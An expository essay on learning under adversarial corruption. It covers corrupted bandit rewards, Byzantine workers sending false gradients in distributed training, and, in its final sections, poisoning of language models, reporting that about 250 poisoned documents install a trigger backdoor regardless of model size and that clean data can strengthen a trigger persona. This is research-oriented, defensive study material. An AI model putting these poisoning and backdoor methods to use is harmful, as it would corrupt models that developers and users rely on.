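With two copies or many, the loss from corruption is of order C/Δ, ignoring logarithms, so when the gap is small, each unit of corruption causes a large loss. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar remove the division by Δ. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm for good, but picks arms that look bad less often. It divides the run into epochs, each about four times as long as the last, and estimates each arm's gap using only the previous epoch's data. It then picks the arms in random order, each about 1/gap² times, up to a limit that rises with each epoch.

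Suppose the adversary adds Cₘ units of corruption in an epoch of Nₘ rounds. Because the order of picks is random, this shifts each arm's estimate by only about Cₘ/Nₘ. An arm that looks good because of this shift is worse than it looks by about the same amount. In the next epoch, the algorithm picks it at most a constant multiple of Nₘ times, so the loss is of order Cₘ. Later epochs don't use the corrupted data, and the error soon fades. Adding up the epochs gives a loss of order C for each arm, or KC for K arms.

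The next table compares the guarantees for two arms, leaving out constants and treating the permitted failure probability as fixed.

| Learner | Needs to know C | Regret on clean data | Extra regret from C units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | Yes | log T/Δ + C | C |
| Fast and slow copies | Yes | log T/Δ | C(log T)²/Δ |
| Parallel copies | No | (log T)²/Δ | C(log T)²/Δ |
| BARBAR | No | log T × log log T/Δ | C |

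BARBAR has the best guarantee for an unknown budget, but the omitted constants are large. With the constants in the published proof and a 5% failure probability, it would still send visitors to both restaurants equally often at the end of the million rounds, even with clean data. The result shows how the loss grows with T and C, but a real site probably should not use the published settings.

This algorithm's loss can actually grow by the factor K. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary turns the good arm's rewards into 0s for one whole epoch. All the arms then look equally good, so the algorithm picks each of them about C times in the next epoch and loses about (K − 1)C. Gupta and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could avoid this factor in general, but showed how to avoid it in several special cases. In one, the adversary can act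 only during an initial stretch of unknown length. The learner can then run ordinary active arm elimination and restart it at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first restart after the corruption stops discards all the corrupted rewards.

### Why the learner must lose something

No algorithm can reduce the loss below order C, even if it knows C. Suppose one restaurant pleases everybody and the other pleases nobody. For the first C rounds, the competitor turns every good report into a bad one. The two restaurants look identical during those rounds, so the site can only guess, and it sends an average of C/2 visitors to the wrong one.

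In this argument, only what visitors really experienced counts. The analysis is harder if the corrupted rewards count as real, because the learner may then gain something during the attack. Lykouris and colleagues handle this case for any learner whose regret on clean data is of order log T. To keep its regret that low, such a learner can try a worse-looking arm only about log T/Δ² times. Dividing a long part of the run into blocks, each twice as long as all the time before it, gives roughly log T blocks, so in at least one of them the expected number of tries doesn't grow with T.

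Suppose that block begins at round C. The adversary makes the best arm look worse than the other by Δ until then, and stops corrupting its rewards afterwards. During the block, the learner tries the best arm so rarely that it has a fair chance of not noticing the change, in which case it loses about 2ΔC. It gained at most about ΔC from following the false rewards before the block, so its net loss is of order C for a fixed gap.

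This second argument need not apply to a learner with weaker guarantees on clean data. Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards chosen by an adversary, keeps its regret to order √T at any level of corruption, provided the corrupted rewards count toward the total. Gupta and colleagues explain that it can still do badly in the genuine rounds and make up for it in the corrupted ones. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a review site, which gains nothing from pleasing fake visitors.

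A loss of order C is much smaller than the unprotected site's loss of about 750 good meals for every unit of corruption. It also means that if the corruption budget C stays fixed while T grows, the loss per round goes to zero, as C/n does for an average.

### An adversary that sees the choice first

So far, the adversary has had to choose its corruption before the learner randomly picks an arm. A stronger adversary sees which arm the learner picks first, and only changes to that arm's reward count against its budget. It might be a malicious visitor who knows which restaurant the site has recommended. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner doesn't know the budget and guarantees a regret of at most R on clean data, there is a problem on which this adversary can use a budget of 2R to make it lose an amount proportional to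 T.

Two cases illustrate the idea. In the first, restaurant A has a mean of 0.5, restaurant B has a mean of 0.4, and the data are clean. Each recommendation of B loses 0.1, so a site that guarantees a regret of at most 550 can recommend B to no more than 5,500 of its million visitors. In the second case, B's true mean is 0.6, but the adversary lowers the expected report by 0.2 each time the site recommends B. The site receives the same data as in the first case, so it behaves the same way. It now loses 0.1 on nearly every visitor, or about 99,000 in all. The adversary makes at most 5,500 changes of 0.2, for a total of 1,100 units.

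An adversary that had to act before the learner chose would need to lower B's reward in every round to be sure of affecting those 5,500 visits, which would take 200,000 units. Randomising protects the learner against this adversary because the learner loses little by trying B occasionally, and the adversary cannot predict when it will do so.

Knowing the budget also helps against the stronger adversary, because the learner can keep testing B until C units of corruption could no longer explain the bad results. Widened intervals do this, and they remain valid when the adversary sees the learner's choice because the C/n limit concerns only the rewards the learner observed. Bogunovic and colleagues get a regret term linear in C when the learner knows C, and an additional term of order C² when it doesn't. Some such penalty for not knowing C is unavoidable if the learner must also achieve the best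 regret on clean data. In the worst case that regret is of order √T, so a budget of order √T is enough to cause a loss of order T. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues with finding a similar separation for ordinary bandits in 2020.

### Restaurants with shared features

A site with thousands of restaurants can't test each one separately. In a linear bandit, the learner describes each option by d numbers, called features, such as price, distance and noise level, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner can then use each visit to one restaurant to help estimate the rewards of others. The ordinary problem with K unrelated arms is the special case where each arm has its own feature, so d = K.

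Here an adversary that sees the choice can force a loss of order dC, as Bogunovic and colleagues proved. Suppose one of ten unrelated restaurants pleases everybody and the other nine please nobody. The competitor falsifies the first hundred reports on the good restaurant and leaves reports on the others alone. All ten look equally bad until the site has tried the good one more than a hundred times. Even if the site tests them one at a time, it will waste about 450 visits on bad restaurants on average before it reaches the good one, while the competitor uses only 100 units of corruption.

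Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, credit He and colleagues with matching this lower bound in 2022, up to logarithmic factors. The regret is then of order d√T + dC when the budget is known and the weights stay fixed. Di and Gu study a harder problem, in which an adversary chooses new weights in every round, changing the true rewards, and may also falsify the observed reward after seeing the learner's choice.

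Algorithms for changing rewards usually estimate the reward of each option by dividing an observed reward by the probability of having picked that option. This corrects for the fact that the learner picks some options rarely. But if an option had a 1% chance, the observation counts a hundred times, and so does any corruption in it. An adversary that must commit in advance gets no benefit from this on average, because the large weight applies only 1% of the time. One that sees the choice can wait for those rare rounds and spend its whole budget there. Di and Gu replace the division with an estimate that limits each observation's influence in a different way, and obtain a regret of order

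√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithmic factors, for K options. Both terms match the best known results for their respective parts of the problem. With a continuous range of options, their method needs a list whose length grows exponentially with d, so an efficient algorithm for that case is still missing.

Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, study rewards that depend on the weighted sum through a curve, such as one that keeps the probability of a click between 0 and 1. The noise may also vary from round to round, for example when some observed click rates come from ten page views and others from ten thousand. On clean data, a learner should give the more precise observations more weight. An adversary can exploit this by corrupting those observations, since a click rate based on many views may have little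 noise and still be false.

Their algorithm gives an observation less weight when uncertainty about similar options is high relative to the noise in the observation, without identifying which rewards are corrupt. The attack on the two restaurants needed little corruption because the first few reports had enormous influence, and this weighting directly addresses that weakness. The corruption adds a term of order d(1 + κ)C to the regret, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve. Their lower bound is of order dC, so the remaining gap depends on κ, which can be large. On the usual logistic curve, the slope at a click rate of 1% is about 0.01, which makes κ about 100.

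All of these linear guarantees hold only if the corruption is limited, and most of the literature also assumes light-tailed noise. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) is one of the few papers that cover both corruption and heavy-tailed noise.

Sometimes the learner needs no special protection. Bogunovic and colleagues consider a site whose available options vary enough from round to round that whatever it picks gives it information about every feature. A greedy learner, which always picks the option that currently looks best, is then robust without knowing C. Early corruption can still mislead the learner for a while, but it keeps getting informative data, so its position is closer to that of someone averaging a passive sample.

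### A fixed share of every arm's rewards

A total budget lets the adversary choose when to corrupt reports but limits how much it can do in the long run. If instead each report is corrupt with probability ε for as long as the site operates, the total corruption grows in proportion to T, and so does the guaranteed limit on the regret. Gupta and colleagues observe that the learner in effect faces arms whose means differ from the true ones by up to ε.

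In the restaurant example, the competitor turns its share of the better restaurant's reports into 0s and its share of the other's into 1s. The averages settle at

0.6(1 − ε) and 0.5(1 − ε) + ε

These are equal when ε is 1/11, or about 9.1%. At that rate, the two restaurants produce statistically identical data, so no algorithm can tell which is better. Above it, the worse restaurant looks better, and a longer run only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer. If the competitor can read each report before deciding whether to change it, 5% is enough.

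When corruption is below 9.1%, a site that recommends the restaurant with the higher average will eventually choose correctly, but it may be unable to prove that it has. With 5% corruption, the averages settle at 0.57 and 0.525. True means of 0.547 and 0.553, which reverse the order, would produce the same averages if the competitor had been helping the first restaurant and harming the second. The site's mistake would be small in that case. In general, picking the higher average loses at most ε/(1 − ε) per visitor, but that loss may recur indefinitely.

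Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study this model when rewards may have no upper limit. The learner tries to find the best arm with high confidence in as few picks as possible. In their example, a researcher surveys academics to find out which department pays best, and some of the answers are wrong. If salaries can be as high as a million dollars, corrupting 10% of the answers could move a department's average by about $100,000. The median would typically move far less, so they define the best arm as the one with the highest median.

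Even the median has an unavoidable bias, U, that more answers can't remove. The adversary can push the best arm down by its U and another arm up by that arm's U. What remains is the effective gap:

effective gap = true gap − U(best arm) − U(other arm)

If the effective gap is zero or less, even infinitely many samples can't guarantee the right choice. If it is positive, the number of picks needed grows like 1 divided by its square. Take two arms with Gaussian rewards whose medians are 0.5 standard deviations apart. At 10% contamination, each arm's U is 0.14 standard deviations, so the effective gap is 0.5 − 2(0.14) = 0.22 standard deviations, and the learner needs about five times as many picks as with clean data. The effective gap reaches zero at about 16.5% contamination.

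Knowing the future helps the adversary very little in this setting. Altschuler and colleagues let one adversary see every reward, past and future, before choosing its false values, while chance still decides which samples it controls. Finding the best arm takes the same number of picks, up to a constant factor, as against an adversary that chooses everything in advance. The adversary gains more from choosing which samples to corrupt, which lowers the highest tolerable corruption rate for the two Gaussian arms from 16.5% to about 10%.

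Active arm elimination needs only small changes to work in this setting, provided the effective gaps are positive. Some faster algorithms for clean data don't carry over. They can drop the best arm early as long as they keep one that is nearly as good, because on clean data these small losses add up to a small total. With contamination, each such comparison adds an unavoidable bias, and the biases accumulate.

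*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) considers rewards with light tails and defines the best arm, as usual, as the one with the highest mean. It gives two algorithms that can find this arm even when a fraction of the samples is corrupted. Finding the best arm doesn't require knowing the arms' true values exactly. For instance, if the false rewards come from the same distribution for every arm, they distort all the medians but can't reverse their order.

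## What happens when the corrupted quantity is a gradient?

Training a machine-learning model means choosing its adjustable numbers, called parameters, to make a measure of error, called the loss, as small as possible. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats with fresh examples, often for many thousands of steps. If the examples are a fair sample, each estimate equals the true gradient plus zero-mean noise.

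The plain average is a special case. Suppose the review site keeps a running estimate x of a restaurant's mean score, and its loss is half the squared distance between x and a diner's score X. The gradient for one review is then x − X. If step number t has size 1/t,

new x = x − (x − X)/t = ((t − 1)x + X)/t

which is exactly the average of the first t scores. Forgeries that shift the average score therefore shift the end point of training by the same amount. Other losses and step sizes weight the examples differently, but training still adds up many noisy gradients, so the noise tends to cancel and a bias does not.

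### A constant bias on a quadratic loss

Take one parameter x and the loss ½μ(x − x*)², where x* is the best value and μ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope steepens away from x*. Suppose each observed gradient is

μ(x − x*) + b + η

where b is a constant bias and η is zero-mean noise with variance σ². With step size γ, the distance from the optimum, e = x − x*, changes according to

new e = (1 − γμ)e − γb − γη

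The noise averages zero, so the mean of e stops changing when it equals (1 − γμ) times itself, minus γb. That happens at

mean of e = −b/μ

The step size cancels out. At this point the true gradient is −b, which offsets the bias b, so the observed gradients average zero and training appears to have finished.

The variance V of e settles where V = (1 − γμ)²V + γ²σ², because each step shrinks the old error and adds fresh noise. Solving this gives

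V = γσ² / (μ(2 − γμ)), or about γσ²/(2μ) for small steps

The table uses μ = 0.5, σ = 2 and a bias of size 0.1, a twentieth of the noise in a single gradient.

| Step size | Steps to close 99% of the initial gap | Typical random error | Offset from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 920 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 9,200 | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 92,000 | 0.020 | 0.2 |

Smaller steps reduce the random error because they average over more examples, but the run takes longer and the offset stays the same. The offset does depend on the curvature. If μ were 0.05, the same bias b would hold the parameter 2 units from its best value. The loss there exceeds the minimum by ½μ(b/μ)², or b²/(2μ).

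### Bias that shrinks with the gradient

Some biases are harmless. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, assume that the squared length of the bias is at most

m × (squared length of the true gradient) + b²

with m below 1. If b is zero, the bias is always shorter than the gradient, so the average step still goes downhill, and the bias disappears at the optimum along with the gradient. In one dimension, a bias that cancels half of every gradient has the same average effect as halving the step size. A practical case is compression, in which a machine saves bandwidth by sending only the k largest of a gradient's d entries. Here m is at most 1 − k/d. Keeping a tenth of the entries can multiply the number of steps by about ten, but it doesn't change where training ends up.

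The additive part, b, keeps training from getting inside a neighbourhood around the optimum. For losses that steepen away from the minimum at least as fast as a quadratic with curvature μ, Ajalloeian and Stich bound the final excess loss by a bias term, b²/(2μ(1 − m)), plus a noise term proportional to the step size. When m = 0, the bias term equals the excess loss calculated above. Training reaches the neighbourhood in a finite number of steps, and further steps don't improve the guarantee.

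When a loss has no curvature, even a bounded gradient bias can push the parameter arbitrarily far from the optimum. In one example, the slope is 1 everywhere beyond x = 1 and the bias is −2. The observed gradient there is −1, so the parameter moves away from the optimum forever, whatever the step size.

An adversary has no reason to make its errors smaller as the model improves, so a defender should expect additive bias unless something in the training procedure forces the errors to shrink.

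### Workers that send false gradients

In distributed training, many machines, called workers, compute gradients from their own data, and a central server averages these gradients to update a shared model. In federated learning, the workers keep their data private, so the server cannot check a gradient against the data it was computed from. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Let δ be the fraction of workers that are Byzantine.

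Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* that one Byzantine worker is enough to defeat plain averaging. The worker's gradient can move the average by any amount, as can a single forged sample with no limit on its value, and the worker can send a new gradient in every round to steer the model anywhere.

The usual defence is to replace the average with a robust aggregator, such as a median or one of the other estimators that limit the influence of outliers. In a simplified form, the aggregator guarantees that

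squared error ≤ r × (average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own average)

where the error is the distance between the aggregator's output and the honest average. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, cite a proof that r cannot be below δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 0.125 when 10% of the workers are Byzantine. The error is then at most about 0.35 times the honest spread, however extreme the false gradients are. If the honest gradients are all identical, the error is zero. Attackers can therefore do damage only within the room that honest disagreement leaves them.

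Many popular aggregators don't meet this standard by themselves. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier of handwritten digits using twenty workers and no attackers. The workers held different data, and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 99% accuracy, but taking the median of each gradient entry reached only 80%, because the median reflected only the workers with common digits.

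Their remedy, bucketing, resembles median-of-means in that the server averages the gradients within small random groups before applying the robust rule. Groups of two raised the median's accuracy to 96%. Averaging in pairs halves the variance of the honest messages but can double the share of messages that contain corruption. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that several standard rules achieve an r of order δ with suitable group sizes, although their bound for the entry-by-entry median also grows with the number of parameters.

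### When honest workers have different data

Suppose a hundred of the review site's local offices, each in a different city, jointly estimate a restaurant chain's mean score, with each city counting equally. Ninety offices send gradients corresponding to an average score of 6, and ten send gradients corresponding to 9. If all the offices are honest and the chain is more popular in ten cities, the correct mean is 6.3. If the ten are Byzantine, the correct mean for the honest offices is 6.0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.15 in one of them.

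Collecting more ratings in each city would only confirm the 6 and the 9. Running more steps would bring the estimate closer to whichever value the server's rule selects. Recruiting more offices wouldn't help either if a tenth of them were still Byzantine.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a general lower bound. Let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between one honest worker's true gradient and the average of all the honest ones. A share δ of the workers can then have gradients that differ from the others' by ζ/√δ. Including or excluding this group changes the average gradient by δ × ζ/√δ, or ζ√δ, and on a quadratic loss it moves the optimum by ζ√δ/μ. Any single answer must be at least half that distance from one of the two optima, so the excess loss is at least

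½μ × (ζ√δ/(2μ))² = δζ²/(8μ)

(The published proof drops a factor of one half and so has 4 in place of 8, which doesn't change the order of the bound.) For the offices, μ is 1 and ζ² is 0.9, which gives an excess loss of about 0.011. This floor applies to every algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power and exact gradients.

The false gradients can look normal. In the mimic attack, from the same paper, every Byzantine worker copies one honest worker. The server receives only gradients computed by honest workers, but it gives the copied worker's data too much weight. With five Byzantine workers out of 25 and different data on each honest worker, the entry-by-entry median reached 64% accuracy on the digits, compared with 93% for the plain average. When the honest workers had similar data, the median reached 91%.

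Differences between honest workers can also grow with the gradient itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore replace the limit ζ² with

ζ² + B² × (squared length of the average honest gradient)

because a fixed limit fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error once δ reaches 1/(2 + B²). This breakdown point is one half if B is zero, one third if B² is 1, and only 10% if B² is 8. Below it, the excess loss is at least

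(1/(8μ)) × δζ² / (1 − (2 + B²)δ)

The construction shows how a minority of attackers can succeed. Two groups, each containing a share δ of the workers, have steep losses with different optima, and one of the groups is Byzantine. The other workers are honest, but their losses are nearly flat, so their gradients barely affect the result. The server in effect has to choose between two groups of equal size. The constant B limits how flat the majority's losses can be compared with the steep ones.

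The floor disappears if ζ is zero and B is small enough. Under these conditions, one setting of the parameters is optimal for every honest worker. As training approaches that setting, all the honest gradients shrink together, so the attackers can distort the aggregate less and less. The aggregator's error then becomes a bias proportional to the gradient, which creates no floor in Ajalloeian and Stich's analysis. Karimireddy and colleagues consider these conditions realistic for models with enough parameters to fit all the data. But no model can fit the data of two workers who give conflicting labels to the same input, just as no single score is right for both a city that averages 6 and one that averages 9.

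### When honest workers share one distribution

If all the honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, ζ is zero and their gradients differ only through sampling noise. A worker that averages its gradient over k examples before sending it reduces the variance of this noise from σ² to σ²/k. More data per worker therefore reduces the damage, because an attacker's gradient must be closer to the honest ones to go undetected.

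In practice, workers use small batches, and if the server looks at each round separately, some error remains however long training runs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove this for any method whose result doesn't change when workers swap gradients within a round. This includes medians, trimmed means and most other common rules. Their worst-case excess loss is at least of order δσ²/μ, the same formula as for differing data, with σ in place of ζ.

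A variant of the office example shows where this comes from. Suppose an honest worker's noise includes a jump of 3 about 10% of the time. In a typical round, about ten gradients out of a hundred are 3 higher than the rest, and the average should include those jumps. Now suppose that honest workers never produce such jumps and ten Byzantine workers forge them. The gradients in any one round look the same, but the correct average now excludes the jumps.

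A server that records which worker sent each gradient can tell these cases apart, because honest jumps come from different workers each time, while forged ones always come from the same ten. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of Byzantine workers could change every round, this record would not help and no algorithm could converge to the optimum. They suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from posing as other workers. A shuffled training set has no fixed workers, so this defence would require a record of where each example came from.

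### Small errors that keep their direction

When the loss is nearly flat over a stretch of training, gradient errors add up as they do in averages. The total effect of an error b that keeps its sign grows in proportion to the number of steps, while that of independent zero-mean errors of typical size s grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. If b is a hundredth of s, the steady error has the larger effect beyond about 10,000 steps.

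On a curved loss, the effect of the steady error levels off at b/μ and that of the random errors at about s√(γ/(2μ)). With the table's curvature of 0.5 and step size of 0.001, the steady error does more harm when it exceeds about 1/63 of the size of the random errors.

Large errors are also easier for an aggregator to discard. An effective attacker therefore keeps its errors small enough to pass for noise and always pushes in the same direction. In the "a little is enough" attack (Baruch et al., 2019), the Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients, then send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack on an image classifier, and accuracy dropped significantly under every robust aggregator they tried that did not use information from earlier training steps.

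Suppose ten of a hundred workers are Byzantine and the honest noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The attackers all send gradients 1.5σ above the true one. About six of the ninety honest gradients lie further out on that side, so the false ones don't stand out. The false gradients move the median by about 0.14σ, the floor for 10% Huber contamination. This shift is in the same direction every round, so the parameter settles away from its best value, at a distance of 0.56 when σ = 2 and μ = 0.5.

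Momentum brings the record of earlier rounds into play. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average to the server:

new average = β × (old average) + (1 − β) × (new gradient)

This average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. If the model moves slowly, the variance of an honest worker's message falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 199 when β is 0.99. The standard deviation drops to 0.07σ, so a false gradient that stays 1.5σ from the truth is 21 standard deviations away. Even if the attackers adjust, they can move the median by only about 0.14 × 0.07σ, or 0.01σ. The parameter then settles about 0.04 from its best value instead of 0.56.

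The server has to average over time before it compares workers. If it took the median in each round and then averaged the medians, the noise would shrink but the shift of 0.14σ would remain.

A long running average also contains gradients from positions the model has since left. The proofs deal with this by making 1 − β proportional to the step size, so that slower training allows longer averages. As the steps shrink, the random error and the room it gives attackers both go to zero. When the honest workers share one distribution, Karimireddy and colleagues find that the average squared gradient over T steps eventually falls in proportion to

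σ × √((r + 1/n)/T)

where n is the number of workers. The attackers therefore slow training down without leaving a floor. They also cancel most of the benefit of extra workers, because r doesn't fall as n grows. With r = 0.125, the formula gives about the same value for a thousand workers as it would for eight workers with no attackers.

### How tight are the error floors?

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, split the error into an optimisation part, which goes to zero with more gradients, and a Byzantine part, which does not. They measure error by the steepness of the loss where training stops, and the Byzantine part is at least of order √r × ζ. For losses that may have many valleys, they give a method that matches this lower bound and uses the fewest possible gradients, up to logarithmic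 factors. For losses with curvature of at least μ everywhere, they also describe their bounds as tight, but the Byzantine error in their upper bound is larger than in their lower bound by a factor of the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature.

Ruan and colleagues extend the comparison to differences that grow with the gradient and separate the effect of noise from that of differing data. The table gives the order of the floor on the squared gradient when rB² is small enough. For suitably curved losses, dividing this floor by μ gives the floor on the excess loss.

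| Why honest gradients differ | Robust aggregation alone | With worker momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise only | rσ² | None |
| Noise and different data | r(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − rB²) | rζ²/(1 − rB²) |
| Noise and different data, with one optimum for all workers | rσ²/(1 − rB²) | None |

With r = 0.125, σ² = 4, ζ² = 1 and B² = 2, the middle row gives 0.83 without momentum and 0.17 with it. If r takes its smallest possible value, δ/(1 − 2δ), the middle row's expression with momentum becomes δζ²/(1 − (2 + B²)δ). The same expression appears in Allouah and colleagues' lower bound for every algorithm, so no aggregator could improve on it by more than a constant factor. A cruder aggregator has a larger r and may have a higher floor.

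To prove that their bounds are tight, Ruan and colleagues construct an aggregator that makes the largest error its guarantee allows, in a consistent direction every round. The errors accumulate into a drift that keeps the model away from the optimum. An aggregator may do better on a particular problem, but its guarantee alone doesn't rule out the drift.

Their experiments on handwritten digits, with 17 workers, fit the theory. With no attackers, momentum made a negligible difference when the workers' data differed greatly and there was little noise, and the robust rules still did worse than plain averaging. When the data were similar and there was a lot of noise, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When four of the workers were Byzantine and the data were noisy and very different across workers, momentum helped against all three attacks tested, but some gap remained.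 They found the same pattern with colour photographs.

Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the error floor from the guarantees either. Malinovsky and colleagues study Muon, a method for training large models that rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions have about the same strength. This limits how far a false gradient can move the model in one step, but updates can still consistently point the wrong way. Their guarantee for a robust version of Muon still includes an additive error term that depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. In tests that included a language model with 38 million parameters, the robust version performed better under attack than the versions of stochastic gradient descent tested.

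## Does extra clean data dilute poisoned training data in language models?

A language model learns by gradient descent to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents, written to change what the model learns. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the collection. Forged ratings in an average work differently, because their effect depends on their share, so an attacker facing twenty times as many clean ratings would need twenty times as many forgeries.

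### The same 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and they ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

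The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish, which is easy to measure through perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the next token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

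The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in every run, although the larger models had processed far more clean text by then.

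Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset any dilution from the extra clean text in the main comparison. The runs on half and double the standard amount of text help separate the two effects, because the model stays the same while the clean text grows fourfold. The attack worked in those runs too, but a weak dilution effect could easily go unnoticed over a fourfold range.

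### Order, fine-tuning and fading

A bandit learner misled early may never collect the data that would correct it. A language model in pre-training receives the same text whatever it has learned, so early poison cannot keep later clean text from reaching it. To test whether the poison's position matters, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. The backdoor in this experiment switched the output from English to German. About four batches of poisoned text were enough to install it at every starting point, even though the last copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

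In other Pythia runs, the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so the number of examples would matter partly because it affects how many such updates occur.

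The result also held in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of example answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack hardly changed. In the language-switching version, the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size.

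"Near-constant" allows for slight growth. The formula that best fitted the Llama results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a fixed success rate, β grows like log log n, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

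The order of the training data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. When the poisoned examples all came first, the backdoor gradually faded during training on harmless ones and had almost disappeared after about 100,000 of them. Continued pre-training on clean text also weakened the Pythia backdoor, but slowly, and the rate depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

### Almost all the evidence about the trigger is poisoned

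The εM result limits how far corruption can shift an average over the whole dataset. For the 13-billion-parameter model, ε is 0.0000016, so if each token contributes at most 1 to an average, the poison can shift that average by at most 0.0000016. The backdoor is consistent with this limit because it barely affects the model's overall behaviour.

But a language model learns what tends to follow each kind of context, rather than a single average. Almost every training example containing the trigger is poisoned, so the corruption fraction for those inputs is close to 1, however much other text the dataset contains. Similarly, if the review site scored each dish separately and a competitor posted 250 bad reviews of a dish that no genuine diner had mentioned, a million honest reviews of other dishes wouldn't change that dish's score.

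Souly and colleagues did not set out to test this interpretation, but several of their findings support it. Poisoning did not change how often Pythia switched language without the trigger, and the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests. At first, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but further clean training soon corrected this. The response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

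The interpretation does not explain why 250 poisoned documents work and 100 do not. A real network uses the same parameters for all contexts, and it takes repeated updates to build a new association. If the network instead stored a separate answer for each context, a single poisoned example could supply a missing answer. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the size of the updates. In one test on GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate (the step size) by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90.

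Shared parameters also explain why the backdoor can fade. Training on clean text changes parameters that the backdoor relies on, even though text without the trigger doesn't show the model how to respond to it. A model that stored a separate entry for each input would keep the backdoor forever. Souly and colleagues found that training on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger, removed most of the language-switching backdoor. They also found that 20 poisoned examples had some lasting effect if they came before the harmless fine-tuning data but none if they came after. Clean data can therefore overwrite what the model learned from the poison or make the poison harder to learn, although it adds no triggered examples to outnumber the poisoned ones.

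### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

If the poison works by linking a behaviour to a trigger, clean examples might even strengthen its effect by showing the model that the behaviour occurs only with that trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found this in fine-tuning (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). Each of their poisoned requests began with the name Michael and asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was a bird name that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to general questions from "Michael". Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, raised that rate to 72%, while the rate for other names stayed low.

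A small regression shows why. Let the strength of the persona be

a × (the request is about birds) + b × (the name is Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every poisoned example has both features and a persona strength of 1, so these examples establish only that a + b = 1. The clean examples have the first feature and a strength of 0, which forces a to 0 and therefore b to 1. The test questions are not about birds, so the response to them depends on b alone. Clarke and colleagues use a version called ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients. Without clean examples, it attributes the persona mainly to the task.

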